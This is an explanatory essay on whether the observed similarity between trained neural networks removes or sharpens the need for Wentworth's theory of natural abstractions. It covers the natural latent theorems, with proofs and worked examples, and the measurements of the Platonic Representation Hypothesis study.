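# What similarity between trained neural networks says about the need for a theory of abstraction

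## What is the question, and what would a theory of abstraction be for?

Neural networks, the programs behind image recognisers and chatbots, often organise what they have learned in similar ways, even when different people trained them on different material. For example, suppose one network has only processed photographs and another has only processed text. If we give the first a set of pictures and the second the captions to those pictures, the image network will usually place pictures of cats close to pictures of dogs and far from pictures of lorries, and the text network will place the captions in much the same arrangement. Researchers call this tendency representational convergence, and some of them think it grows stronger as networks become more capable.

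John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), has been developing a theory of abstraction since around 2020. Such a theory would be a mathematical account of which summaries of the world different learners must share, and under what conditions. If experiments already show that networks share concepts, proving that they must do so may look like wasted effort. Alternatively, the experiments may be the best reason yet to want a proof. Deciding between these views requires defining some terms first.

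### Representations and latent variables

A neural network is a long calculation divided into stages called layers. Each layer consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the previous layer according to a set of weights and passes on a single number, its activation. To set the weights, a training program repeatedly runs the network on examples from a large body of data, scores the output (for example, on whether it predicted the next word correctly), and nudges every weight in the direction that would have improved the score. Engineers choose the score but not what the numbers in the middle layers stand for, so it counts as a finding when two networks turn out alike.

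A network's representation of an input at a given layer is the list of activations of all the neurons in that layer. This list is a vector, often with thousands of entries. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a representation as a function f: X → ℝⁿ, which assigns a vector of n numbers to every input in some domain X, such as the set of all photographs. Within a single network, two inputs are similar if their vectors point in similar directions. In one language model, for example, the vector for "dog" lies near those for "pet" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses" (Quanta Magazine, *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026).

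Comparing the vectors of two networks directly makes no sense, because the 500th neuron of one has no particular counterpart in the other, which may not even have 500 neurons. Researchers instead compare how similar the same pairs of things are within each network. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the similarity is 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.15 for dog and lorry, and 0.1 for cat and lorry in an image network, and 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05 for the same pairs in a text network. The underlying vectors may have nothing in common, but the pairs rank in the same order in both networks. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described the method to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities". Agreement is rarely complete. If wolves are added, dogs may be closer to wolves in one network and closer to cats in the other.

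In probability theory, a latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain what people do observe. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an essay from Wentworth's research programme, illustrates it with a die. Alice has a long run of numbers and models them as rolls of one biased die. The bias is a latent variable, which Alice can only estimate from the rolls. Bob models the same numbers with a large, complicated neural network. Whenever the two try to bet on the next roll, they find that they would offer roughly the same odds. Yet inspecting Bob's network shows only activations, none of them labelled "bias".

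The convergence experiments are about representations, while Wentworth's theory is about latent variables, and a result about one does not automatically apply to the other. Bob's activations may well encode the bias, perhaps mixed with much else, but someone has to show that they do.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, all rattling about, but the rest of the gearbox responds to one number, the angle through which the gear has turned. Something similar happens with balls bouncing around elastically in a closed box. Chaos soon scrambles any knowledge of where each ball was, and what survives is the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. In both cases a short summary holds everything that matters at a distance, and it is a summary that people already use. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*,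 proposed that most of the world is like this, and split the proposal into three sub-claims:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, what matters far away from the system fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
2. Convergence: learners of many different designs arrive at, and use, approximately the same summaries.
3. Human-compatibility: these are the summaries that people use in everyday thought and language.

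Wentworth classed abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical. To test them, one would run a detailed simulation of something realistic, compute how much information survives at a distance, and check whether that information looks like anything a person would recognise. The obvious way of computing it takes far too much computation, and much of the early theory was an attempt to find a more efficient one. Convergence was to be the more mathematical part. Wentworth wanted theorems about which learners will acquire which abstractions in which environments, but admitted at the time to not being sure what those theorems should be. Experiments would help to find out which theorems to aim for. Experimenters would train a predictor in a simulated world whose abstractions they already knew, then look for those abstractions inside the predictor.

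The similarity findings bear most directly on the sub-claim that Wentworth hoped to settle largely by proof, which is why a theory of abstraction might seem redundant.

Another way of dividing up the hypothesis makes the overlap look smaller. *Natural Abstractions*, a March 2023 review of Wentworth's work by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, separates a universality hypothesis from a redundant information hypothesis. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that those abstractions are, mathematically, functions of information that one can recover from many different parts of a system, as one can work out a gear's speed of rotation from any small patch of it. Two networks could agree perfectly without providing evidence for or against this second hypothesis. The review also points out that no theorem in the programme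 at the time implied any form of universality.

Readers pressed Wentworth from the start on how much agreement the hypothesis requires. In the discussion under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one commenter objected that abstractions differ between languages, cultures and even academic fields, although human brains are all built to nearly the same plan. Another described traditional Polynesian navigators, who follow a voyage by imagining a third "reference" island and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook the third island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators had great difficulty with bird's-eye maps.

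Wentworth replied to the general objection with the example of snow. A prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island will probably never form the concept, and the hypothesis does not require it to. The hypothesis is that the available abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people who both have an intuitive notion of snow will not have notions that are arbitrarily close yet different. This is a reasonable answer, but if learners may pick different abstractions from a shared set, a difference between two learners no longer counts against the hypothesis by itself. A fair test has to specify in advance which learners should pick the same ones.

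### What the theory was meant to provide

The original motive came from AI alignment. People care about their friends, trees and, in an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, British pantomime, and they cared about such things long before anyone had heard of the quantum fields that make them up. In the vocabulary above, human values take latent variables as inputs. To act on those values, an AI system needs something inside it that corresponds to the same latent variables, and anyone checking the system has to be able to find it. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, face the same problem when they discover a pattern of activations and have to say what in the world it stands for.

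*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) connects the difficulty to a point popularized by the philosopher W. V. Quine: two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have radically different internal structures. Alice and Bob are in this position, so their agreement about the odds doesn't assure Alice that anything in Bob's network corresponds to the bias.

The theory is supposed to supply that assurance. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the values of Bob's latent variables could work out the value of hers. This has to hold for every model Bob might have, within a few stated assumptions. Their answer is that her variable must be what they call a natural latent. A similarity score describes the networks that have been measured, whereas this kind of guarantee would also cover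 a system nobody has built yet, if it met the assumptions. The same reasoning would apply to science, where one might want to know which of today's concepts will survive into the next theory, as Newtonian gravity survives in general relativity as a limiting case.

The "holy grail" of the 2021 plan was an algorithm that could take any environment and return its abstractions in a standard format. Wentworth likened it to a thermometer. The final test of the hypothesis would be to run the algorithm on the real world and see whether people recognised the abstractions it returned. Erik and colleagues added that a good formal account of abstraction might help researchers find sound definitions of slippery terms such as "agency" and "modularity", though they thought this unlikely. They agreed much more readily that whether universality is true matters for how hard alignment will be.

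### The evidence and the possible answers

Three kinds of experiment provide evidence about convergence. Similarity scores measure how closely two networks match in which inputs they represent as similar, as in the table of cats, dogs and lorries. In model stitching, an experimenter joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained connecting layer and checks whether the combined network still works. In searches for shared features, researchers look for single neurons, or single directions in a representation, that respond to the same property of the input in several networks.

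Huh and colleagues drew on all three when they proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Phillip Isola, the team's senior member, told Quanta Magazine that half the field finds the idea obvious and the other half obviously wrong.

What would such findings mean for a theory of abstraction? Four answers are worth taking seriously. More than one can be right, because the theory has several uses and the findings may make it unnecessary for one use but not another.

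The theory might be redundant. Its first stated purpose was to help test whether different systems share abstractions, and experimenters can test that directly. Erik and colleagues leaned towards this view for that purpose. They thought that interpretability work was already making progress on universality, while the theory had not led to a major empirical test almost two years after Wentworth announced the project. For the purpose of defining values, they compared the theory to measure theory, the rigorous foundation of probability, because people do a great deal of useful probability without it.

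The findings might instead strengthen the case for a theory of abstraction. Wentworth and Lorell cite the study by Huh and colleagues, along with the success of grafting and merging networks and the fact that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. They conclude that shared concepts are, to a large extent, the default outcome, but that we lack the mathematics to say when this outcome is guaranteed. On this view, the experiments have established a regularity that a theory should explain.

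A third possibility is that the theory has become more urgent. Researchers have already devised a way to translate one language model's internal representations of sentences into another's, according to Quanta Magazine. If people start to rely on shared concepts to check or control AI systems, they will need to know where those concepts stop being shared. They can't learn this from a match that has held in every case so far.

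Finally, the findings might reflect something other than natural abstractions. They could partly reflect the measuring method. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) reports that, according to research at the Swiss university, similarity scores can rise with model size even if the models share no more structure than before, although agreement about which items are close neighbours persisted. The findings could also reflect the test material. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, objected in Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions in one well-known comparison contain very similar information by design.

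The similarities between networks could also come from the learners and the data people give them. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay of May 2026, draws a parallel with sharks and dolphins, which have very different ancestors but came to look alike because both needed to move fast through water. Networks under similar pressures might come to resemble one another in the same way, and a different architecture or training method might then remove the resemblance. *An Ontology of Representations*, another essay of 2026, emphasizes the data. It argues that networks converge on the statistical signature of the world at human scale, as human instruments and theories have recorded it. A learner with other instruments might then have no reason to arrive at the same concepts.

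## What does the theory of natural latents prove, and what does it assume?

To make Alice's question about Bob's model precise, Wentworth and Lorell split the data into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two patches of a photograph or observations of the same place on two different days. Each agent has a generative model, meaning a joint probability distribution over the data and the agent's own latent variable (Λᴬ for Alice, Λᴮ for Bob). The two models have the same joint distribution over X₁ and X₂, but their latent variables can differ in any way, provided that each meets a condition called mediation.

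### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if the two are independent given Λ:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]

In other words, someone who already knows Λ learns nothing about X₂ by looking at X₁. The bias of Alice's die is an example of such a Λ. A long run of sixes makes another six more likely only because it is evidence about the bias, so earlier rolls don't help someone who already knows the bias predict the next one.

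A latent variable Λ is redundant over X₁ and X₂ if either part alone is enough to work it out. That is, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle's colour, which one can recover from any of several small patches of a picture of the bicycle.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions, which is hard because one sets a minimum on what the variable contains and the other sets a maximum. A mediator must contain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, but it can contain much more, as X₁ itself does. A redundant variable can contain only information that is fully present in both parts. It may contain no information at all, since a constant can be worked out from either part.

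The standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two well-separated chunks of the gas. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either chunk, so the temperature is (nearly) redundant. It also mediates between the chunks, because chaotic collisions have scrambled everything else, so once we know the temperature, the details of one chunk don't help us predict the details of the other. A cruder variable, such as whether the gas is above 50°C, would be redundant but would not mediate, because two chunks at 60°C have more in common than being above 50°C.

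Real systems satisfy the conditions only approximately, and the theory measures the shortfall in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Approximate redundancy means that

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each i

where H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the conditional entropy, roughly the number of bits that someone who knows Xᵢ would still need, on average, to pin down Λ. The mediation error is the number of bits that X₁ still reveals about X₂ to someone who knows Λ. An earlier essay from the same programme, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, cautions that low entropy is all that "approximately determined" means here. It may or may not follow that some function of Xᵢ equals Λ with high probability.

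### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem concerns two latent variables over the same data. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. For two observables and no approximation, a short argument proves it:

1. Fix any value λ that Λ can take. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ = λ.
2. Since f₁(X₁) depends only on X₁ and f₂(X₂) depends only on X₂, these two quantities are also independent given Λ = λ.
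3. By redundancy, both quantities equal Λ′. So, given Λ = λ, Λ′ is independent of itself.
4. Let p be the probability that Λ′ takes some particular value v, given Λ = λ. By independence, the probability that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal v is p × p. But the two are always equal, so this probability is also just p. The equation p = p² holds only if p is 0 or 1.
5. So for each λ there is a single value of Λ′ that has probability 1, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

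Intuitively, a mediator is the only channel through which X₁ and X₂ can share information. A redundant variable is information present in both, so it must have come through that channel.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem by manipulating diagrams of which variables depend on which, adding up the errors at each step. If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, then someone who knows Λ has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′.

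### When Alice can count on a translation

Suppose that Alice's latent is natural. Because it is redundant, she can write it as a function of the data, either f₁(X₁) or f₂(X₂), and these functions can also be computed in Bob's model. They always match in Alice's model, so they always match in Bob's, because the two models make the same predictions. Bob's latent mediates by assumption. The theorem then applies, with Bob's latent as the mediator and Alice's as the redundant variable. Alice can therefore conclude, without looking inside Bob's model, that her latent Λᴬ is a function of his latent Λᴮ.

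The converse is also true: only natural latents come with this guarantee. Suppose that Alice's latent mediates, and that it is a function of Bob's latent whatever latent Bob uses. Bob might be lazy and simply use X₁. The rules allow this, because someone who knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it from X₂, so X₁ trivially mediates. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ as well, and that is exactly redundancy. (The assumption that Alice's latent mediates is doing some work here. Without it a constant would qualify, since a constant is a function of anything Bob might have.)

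The lazy Bob example also shows that "is a function of" can be a weak guarantee. Suppose Bob's latent is a list of every molecule's position and velocity in one chunk of the gas. The temperature is a function of that list, as the theorem requires, but Bob's model need not represent temperature as a separate quantity. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the function can be, so Alice may have great trouble extracting the information even though she can be sure it is there.

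If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent is both a mediator and redundant. The theorem then applies in both directions, so each latent is a function of the other. They can differ only by an invertible relabelling, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do. A pair of observables therefore has at most one natural latent, apart from such relabellings. It is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable.

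Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people who want to be understood could use words that refer to natural latents. Listeners would still have to figure out which latent each word refers to, and which parts of the world that latent is defined over.

### A worked example with coins

Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches of flips.

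The bias mediates between the batches exactly. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant. Carol can determine it with certainty from the first batch and can usually infer it from the second, because the same side normally has the majority in both. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that seeing only the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

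A rough estimate gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the two medians are likely to disagree only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That band covers about 6% of the range. The median has about 1 bit of uncertainty inside the band and almost none outside it, so the average should be around 0.06 bits.

With a mediation error of 0 and a redundancy error of 0.058 bits, the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. Without knowing the bias, the uncertainty is about 1 bit, so at most about an eighth of it remains. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero.

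The example illustrates the theorem, but neither variable in it is strictly a natural latent. The median fails to mediate, because a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time have the same median but produce very different batches. The bias fails the entropy condition, because no finite number of flips can determine it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent because the first 500 rolls and the last 500 give nearly the same estimate, but they offer this as an informal example. To satisfy the condition as written, one would first have to round the bias, which would discard some of the information the batches share.

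### When there is no natural latent to find

None of this implies that a natural latent exists. In the exact case, X₁ and X₂ have one if and only if there is a quantity that one can compute from either variable alone, always with the same result, and the two variables are independent given its value.

Many pairs of variables have no such quantity. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two yes-or-no readings, each equally likely to be yes, which agree 90% of the time. All four combinations sometimes occur, so only a constant always comes out the same from both readings. A constant does not mediate, because the readings are correlated. Allowing approximation doesn't help. A constant leaves unexplained all 0.53 bits of information that the readings share. A copy of X₁ mediates perfectly, but someone who sees only X₂ still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it.

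Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen point out in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that constants and copies are available as latents for every pair of variables. A candidate natural latent is therefore interesting only if its errors are well below theirs.

Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents wherever most of the information about a system's state is lost over time but some part is conserved. If X₁ is the state now and X₂ is the state much later, the conserved part can be recovered from either, and nothing else about X₁ helps to predict X₂. We need observations to find out how much of the world is like this and how much is like the two unreliable readings.

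### Latents that the data do not settle

Much of the work since the paper has been about a looser kind of natural latent, called stochastic. A stochastic natural latent still has to mediate, but instead of redundancy it requires only that someone who has seen X₁ learns nothing more about Λ by also seeing X₂, and vice versa. Neither observable has to determine the value of Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call the stricter kind, which the theorems above use, deterministic.

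A reader offered an everyday example in a comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), the essay in which Wentworth and Lorell first announced a link between stochastic and deterministic natural latents. The temperature affects whether your mirror is foggy and whether you have goosebumps. Suppose that the mirror and your skin are independent given the temperature, and that you learn as much about the temperature from either one as from both. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, although you still don't know what it is. The corresponding deterministic latent is roughly whether the temperature is in the range where mirrors fog. Another reader pointed out that this works only if goosebumps appear and disappear at about the same temperature as the fog.

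Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in a dataset, because one can search for three variables where each mediates between the other two. It would therefore be convenient if a deterministic natural latent existed whenever a stochastic one did. This is easy to show in the exact case, where the possible values of X₁ and X₂ divide into separate blocks. X₁ and X₂ always fall in the same block, and they are independent within it. The block's label is a deterministic natural latent, and adding random noise to it gives a stochastic one.

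The approximate case took much longer. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in August 2025, but Harwood and Gillen found a fatal flaw in it. One step replaces the latent with a fresh random draw based on a single observable. The proof claimed that the resulting error is at most a small multiple of the original error, but Harwood and Gillen's counterexamples showed that it can grow without limit. The theorems about Alice and Bob do not depend on this step. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) repaired the step by measuring errors differently, which left the original claim unproved. Numerical searches suggested that the original claim was still true. In the worst case that Harwood and Gillen found, the best deterministic latent had about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

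A valid proof arrived in August 2026. Lorell (2026), in *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, spent about a month working on it with AI language models and wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It covers any X₁ and X₂ with finitely many possible values. For any latent Λ over them, there is a deterministic function Γ of the data such that

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁)]

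where I(A; B | C) is the number of bits that B reveals about A to someone who already knows C. The left side is the total error of Γ as a deterministic natural latent, and the bracket on the right is the total error of Λ as a stochastic one. The constant C in front of the bracket is 1771. One reader had already written out the conjecture in Lean independently, without AI, and confirmed that the new proof establishes that version too.

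The theorem's usefulness depends heavily on the size of the constant. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 17.7 bits. This guarantee is worthless for two yes-or-no observables, because a latent that always takes the same value has an error of at most 1 bit. In the discussion under Lorell's essay, contributors brought the constant down to 698 and then to 96, which would lower the guaranteed limit to 0.96 bits. They also showed that the constant cannot be lower than about 1.948. Lorell expects the true value to be between 2 and 5, and a proof with a constant that small would make the result much more useful. Another contributor has since produced a Lean proof for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

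One stronger version of the result is false. It would have required the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, while keeping its redundancy error within a fixed multiple of the stochastic one's. The AI model Claude Opus 5 supplied the counterexample, which uses a pair of readings like the ones above. A stochastic latent that reports X₁ one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank improves mediation slightly, with a redundancy error of only 0.0047 bits. A deterministic latent can't randomize its reports in this way, and any improvement in mediation gives it a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits. The ratio between the two errors grows without limit as the reports become rarer.

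### What the theorems take for granted

The guarantee that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's rests on three assumptions about the two of them:

1. They agree on predictions: both models assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else in the world.
2. They divide the data into the same observables.
3. Mediation holds in both models, so that each agent's latent accounts for all of the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

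The third assumption is the mildest. Scientists usually want their latent variables to explain the correlations in the data, and if Bob's latent falls slightly short of this, the error bound grows only by the shortfall.

The division into observables is a more substantial assumption, because it determines which latents are natural. A single roll of a die gives very little information about the die's bias, so the bias is far from redundant over individual rolls. It is much closer to redundant over two batches of 500 rolls. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X₁ and X₂ as separate in space or time. Very different agents might plausibly share that division, but it does not follow from the mathematics.

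Agreement on predictions is the most delicate of the three. The theorems tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they require exact agreement. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier essay from the programme, shows how a small disagreement can lead to very different latents. In its example, a communication channel carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, Bob is almost certain that the output is random noise, and each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The whole message is a natural latent between input and output for Alice, and the empty latent is natural for Bob, both to within about a billionth of a bit. Their latents differ by a million bits, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, meaning that 50 bits of evidence would be enough to convert either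 of them to the other's view.

One reader questioned whether this is a defect. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists think about the whole brain, so perhaps a little evidence should sometimes lead to very different concepts. That seems right for Alice and Bob, who believe very different things about the channel, but it leaves the theory without a general way to tell when two agents' predictions are close enough. The essay offers a partial remedy. If both agents build their latents by redrawing each observable at random given the others, there is a limit on how much the latents can differ in what they imply about the data. The limit is loose, and it gets looser as the number of observables grows.

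This gap matters for any application to neural networks, since two separately trained networks will never agree exactly. A more basic problem is that the theorems are about probability distributions and the variables in them. They don't involve training, network activations, or the distances between inputs that similarity scores compare. The proofs don't use the evidence of convergence that motivated them. To apply the theorems to a real network, someone would have to specify its X₁ and X₂, the probabilities it assigns to them, and which function of its activations counts as its latent.

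The theorems do not imply that a learner will use a natural latent when one exists. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect it. A system that has to predict one thing from another through a narrow bottleneck should tend to keep the smallest mediator, because keeping more would waste capacity. A system that has to reach the same conclusions when any single input is missing should tend to track redundant information, and the natural latent is the largest redundant variable. Both arguments are plausible, but proving either would require a mathematical description of the learner, which the paper does not provide.

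## What did the Platonic representation study measure and find?

The current debate about convergence began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola of MIT presented at a machine-learning conference in 2024. According to Quanta Magazine, the work began in Isola's lab in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when it was increasingly clear that larger networks trained on more data did better at many tasks, but not why. The result was a position paper, which argues for a view using a survey of other people's findings and a few new measurements. Other groups have since rechecked those measurements and disputed some of the conclusions.

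Huh and colleagues claim that good networks are alike because they model reality, or more exactly the joint probability distribution of the events that produce the data. A photograph of an apple and the word "apple" are two projections of the same thing, and a learner that models either kind of data well enough should recover the reality that produced both. The name "Platonic" comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects on the wall. The paper also proposes causes for the convergence and gives a mathematical argument for an idealised world, but its measurements test only whether networks are similar and whether stronger networks are more similar.

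### Why researchers compare similarities instead of vectors

The axes of a representation are arbitrary, because you can shuffle the neurons within a layer, shuffle their outgoing weights to match, and get a network that computes exactly the same thing. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) pointed this out in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights, then paired neurons across the networks by how closely their activations correlated. The correlations ranged from about 0.3 for the worst pairs to near 1 for the best.

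Like shuffling, rotating all of a layer's vectors together is harmless if the next layer's weights undo the rotation. Suppose one network represents a cat as (1, 0) and a dog as (0.8, 0.6), and a second network has the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees, with the cat at (0, 1) and the dog at (−0.6, 0.8). We can compare two vectors by their inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The inner product of the two cat vectors is 0, as if the networks had nothing in common, but the inner product of cat and dog is 0.8 in both networks.

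Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) showed this in *SVCCA* with two small trained networks. The most active neurons in one network looked quite unlike those in the other, but once the researchers aligned the two sets of axes, the representations were nearly identical.

Huh and colleagues therefore describe a representation f by its table of inner products, which they call a kernel:

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

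For an image network and a text network, row 7 of the image table is for the seventh image and row 7 of the text table is for that image's caption, so the entries in the two tables correspond.

### Two ways to score a match

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a way of comparing such tables. First, subtract from each neuron's activations their average over all the inputs. Then compute the two tables, K and L, and combine them:

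CKA(K, L) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

The top of the fraction is large when the pairs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. The bottom cancels out differences in overall scale, as in a correlation, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

CKA is unaffected by rotation and overall scale, but it changes when a network stretches its representation more in some directions than in others. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score unaffected by any such stretching would be useless for layers with at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, because it would give the same value for different representations.

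They also proposed a sanity check for similarity measures, which should match each layer of a network to the same layer of another network that differs only in its random starting weights. In tests on ten small image classifiers, CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, against 15.1% for the best version of Raghu and colleagues' method. CKA was also higher between wider networks, an early sign that similarity might grow with size.

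Huh and colleagues mostly used a different score, neighbour overlap. For each input i, find the k other inputs that are most similar to it in network A, and call this set Nᴬ(i). Do the same in network B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common over all n inputs:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k

Here is an invented example with six inputs and k = 2. To keep the arithmetic easy, each network represents an input by a single number, and an input's neighbours are the two other inputs whose numbers are closest to its own.

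| Input | Image network | Text network | Neighbours in image network | Neighbours in text network | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 9 | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
| dog | 2 | 10 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| wolf | 3 | 13 | dog, cat | sledge, dog | 1 |
| sledge | 9 | 15 | car, lorry | wolf, dog | 0 |
| car | 12 | 2 | lorry, sledge | lorry, cat | 1 |
| lorry | 14 | 0 | car, sledge | car, cat | 1 |

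The networks share 7 of a possible 12 neighbours, so the overlap is about 0.58. The image network groups the sledge with the vehicles, while the text network puts it next to the wolf and the dog, perhaps because the words turn up in the same stories. The overlap doesn't depend on the neighbours' order or distance.

A score of 0.58 is less impressive than it may sound, because two unrelated networks would be expected to score 0.4 on so few inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that the chance level is k/(n − 1). If network B's neighbours were chosen at random from the n − 1 other inputs, each would have a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among network A's. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098.

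Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models that process the same kind of data. They considered CKA too strict for their purpose because it takes every pair of inputs into account, and it may not matter exactly how dissimilar an orange is from Bill Gates. Among 1,024 inputs, each has 10 nearest neighbours and 1,013 non-neighbours, so nearly all the pairs CKA takes into account are non-neighbours. When they restricted CKA to near neighbours, the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours.

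This is a sensible reason, but a trend is less convincing when the researchers picked the measure after another one had failed to show it. To their credit, they reported the failure. They also found that most of the measures they tried gave similar results across pairs of vision models, though the choice made more difference for pairs of image and text models.

### Stronger vision models are more alike

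The first of the two main experiments compared 78 vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers, a modern design, in sizes from "tiny" to "giant". Another 60 were ResNets, smaller networks of an older design, trained on various photographs and computer-generated images. The last was an untrained ResNet with random weights.

Huh and colleagues measured competence with 19 image-classification tasks from the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. For each task, they left the network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its representations. This tests transfer, meaning how useful a representation is for tasks other than the one the network was trained on. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78 models.

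Huh and colleagues then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and measured the average neighbour overlap within each group, using k = 10 and 1,000 photographs of places. The groups that solved more tasks had higher overlap. The strong models formed a tight cluster, while the weak ones differed from the strong ones and from each other.

The study found a correlation across existing models and did not vary competence while holding everything else fixed. If the strongest models are mainly large transformers trained on photographs, part of their similarity may come from their shared design and data. The result also concerns one kind of data, as in most earlier similarity research.

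### Better language models match vision models more closely

The second experiment compared models trained on different kinds of data, which removed one source of similarity. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision transformers trained in several ways, and the captions to language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA).

A language model produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the researchers averaged these to get one vector per caption at each layer. Because nobody knew in advance which layers should correspond, they computed the neighbour overlap for every pairing of a vision layer with a language layer, again with k = 10, and kept the highest score. When they used only the vector for the caption's last token instead of the average, they found no strong match.

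The study ranked the language models by how well each one predicted about four million tokens of web text. Models that predicted better matched the vision models more closely, and the relationship was roughly linear. More capable vision models also tended to match the language models better.

The highest scores came from CLIP, a family of vision models that learn from images and captions together. Because CLIP's training includes text, its high scores are expected and don't show whether models trained separately on images and text become similar. CLIP's match with the language models fell after further training on image classification. Models such as DINOv2, which learn from images without any text, provide better evidence, and the upward trend appeared in them too.

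Huh and colleagues also checked whether language models that matched DINOv2 more closely were better at other tasks. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose roughly linearly with the closeness of the match. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, scores stayed low until the match was fairly close and then rose sharply.

### How strong is a match of 0.16?

The highest overlap between a vision model and a language model was 0.16, on a scale where identical neighbourhoods would score 1. On average, an image's ten nearest neighbours and its caption's ten nearest neighbours had 1.6 members in common. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours, so the overlap was about sixteen times the chance level, but more than eight in ten neighbours still differed.

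Huh and colleagues left open how to interpret this number. The models might match strongly, with the remaining gap being noise, or they might differ in major ways that nobody has explained.

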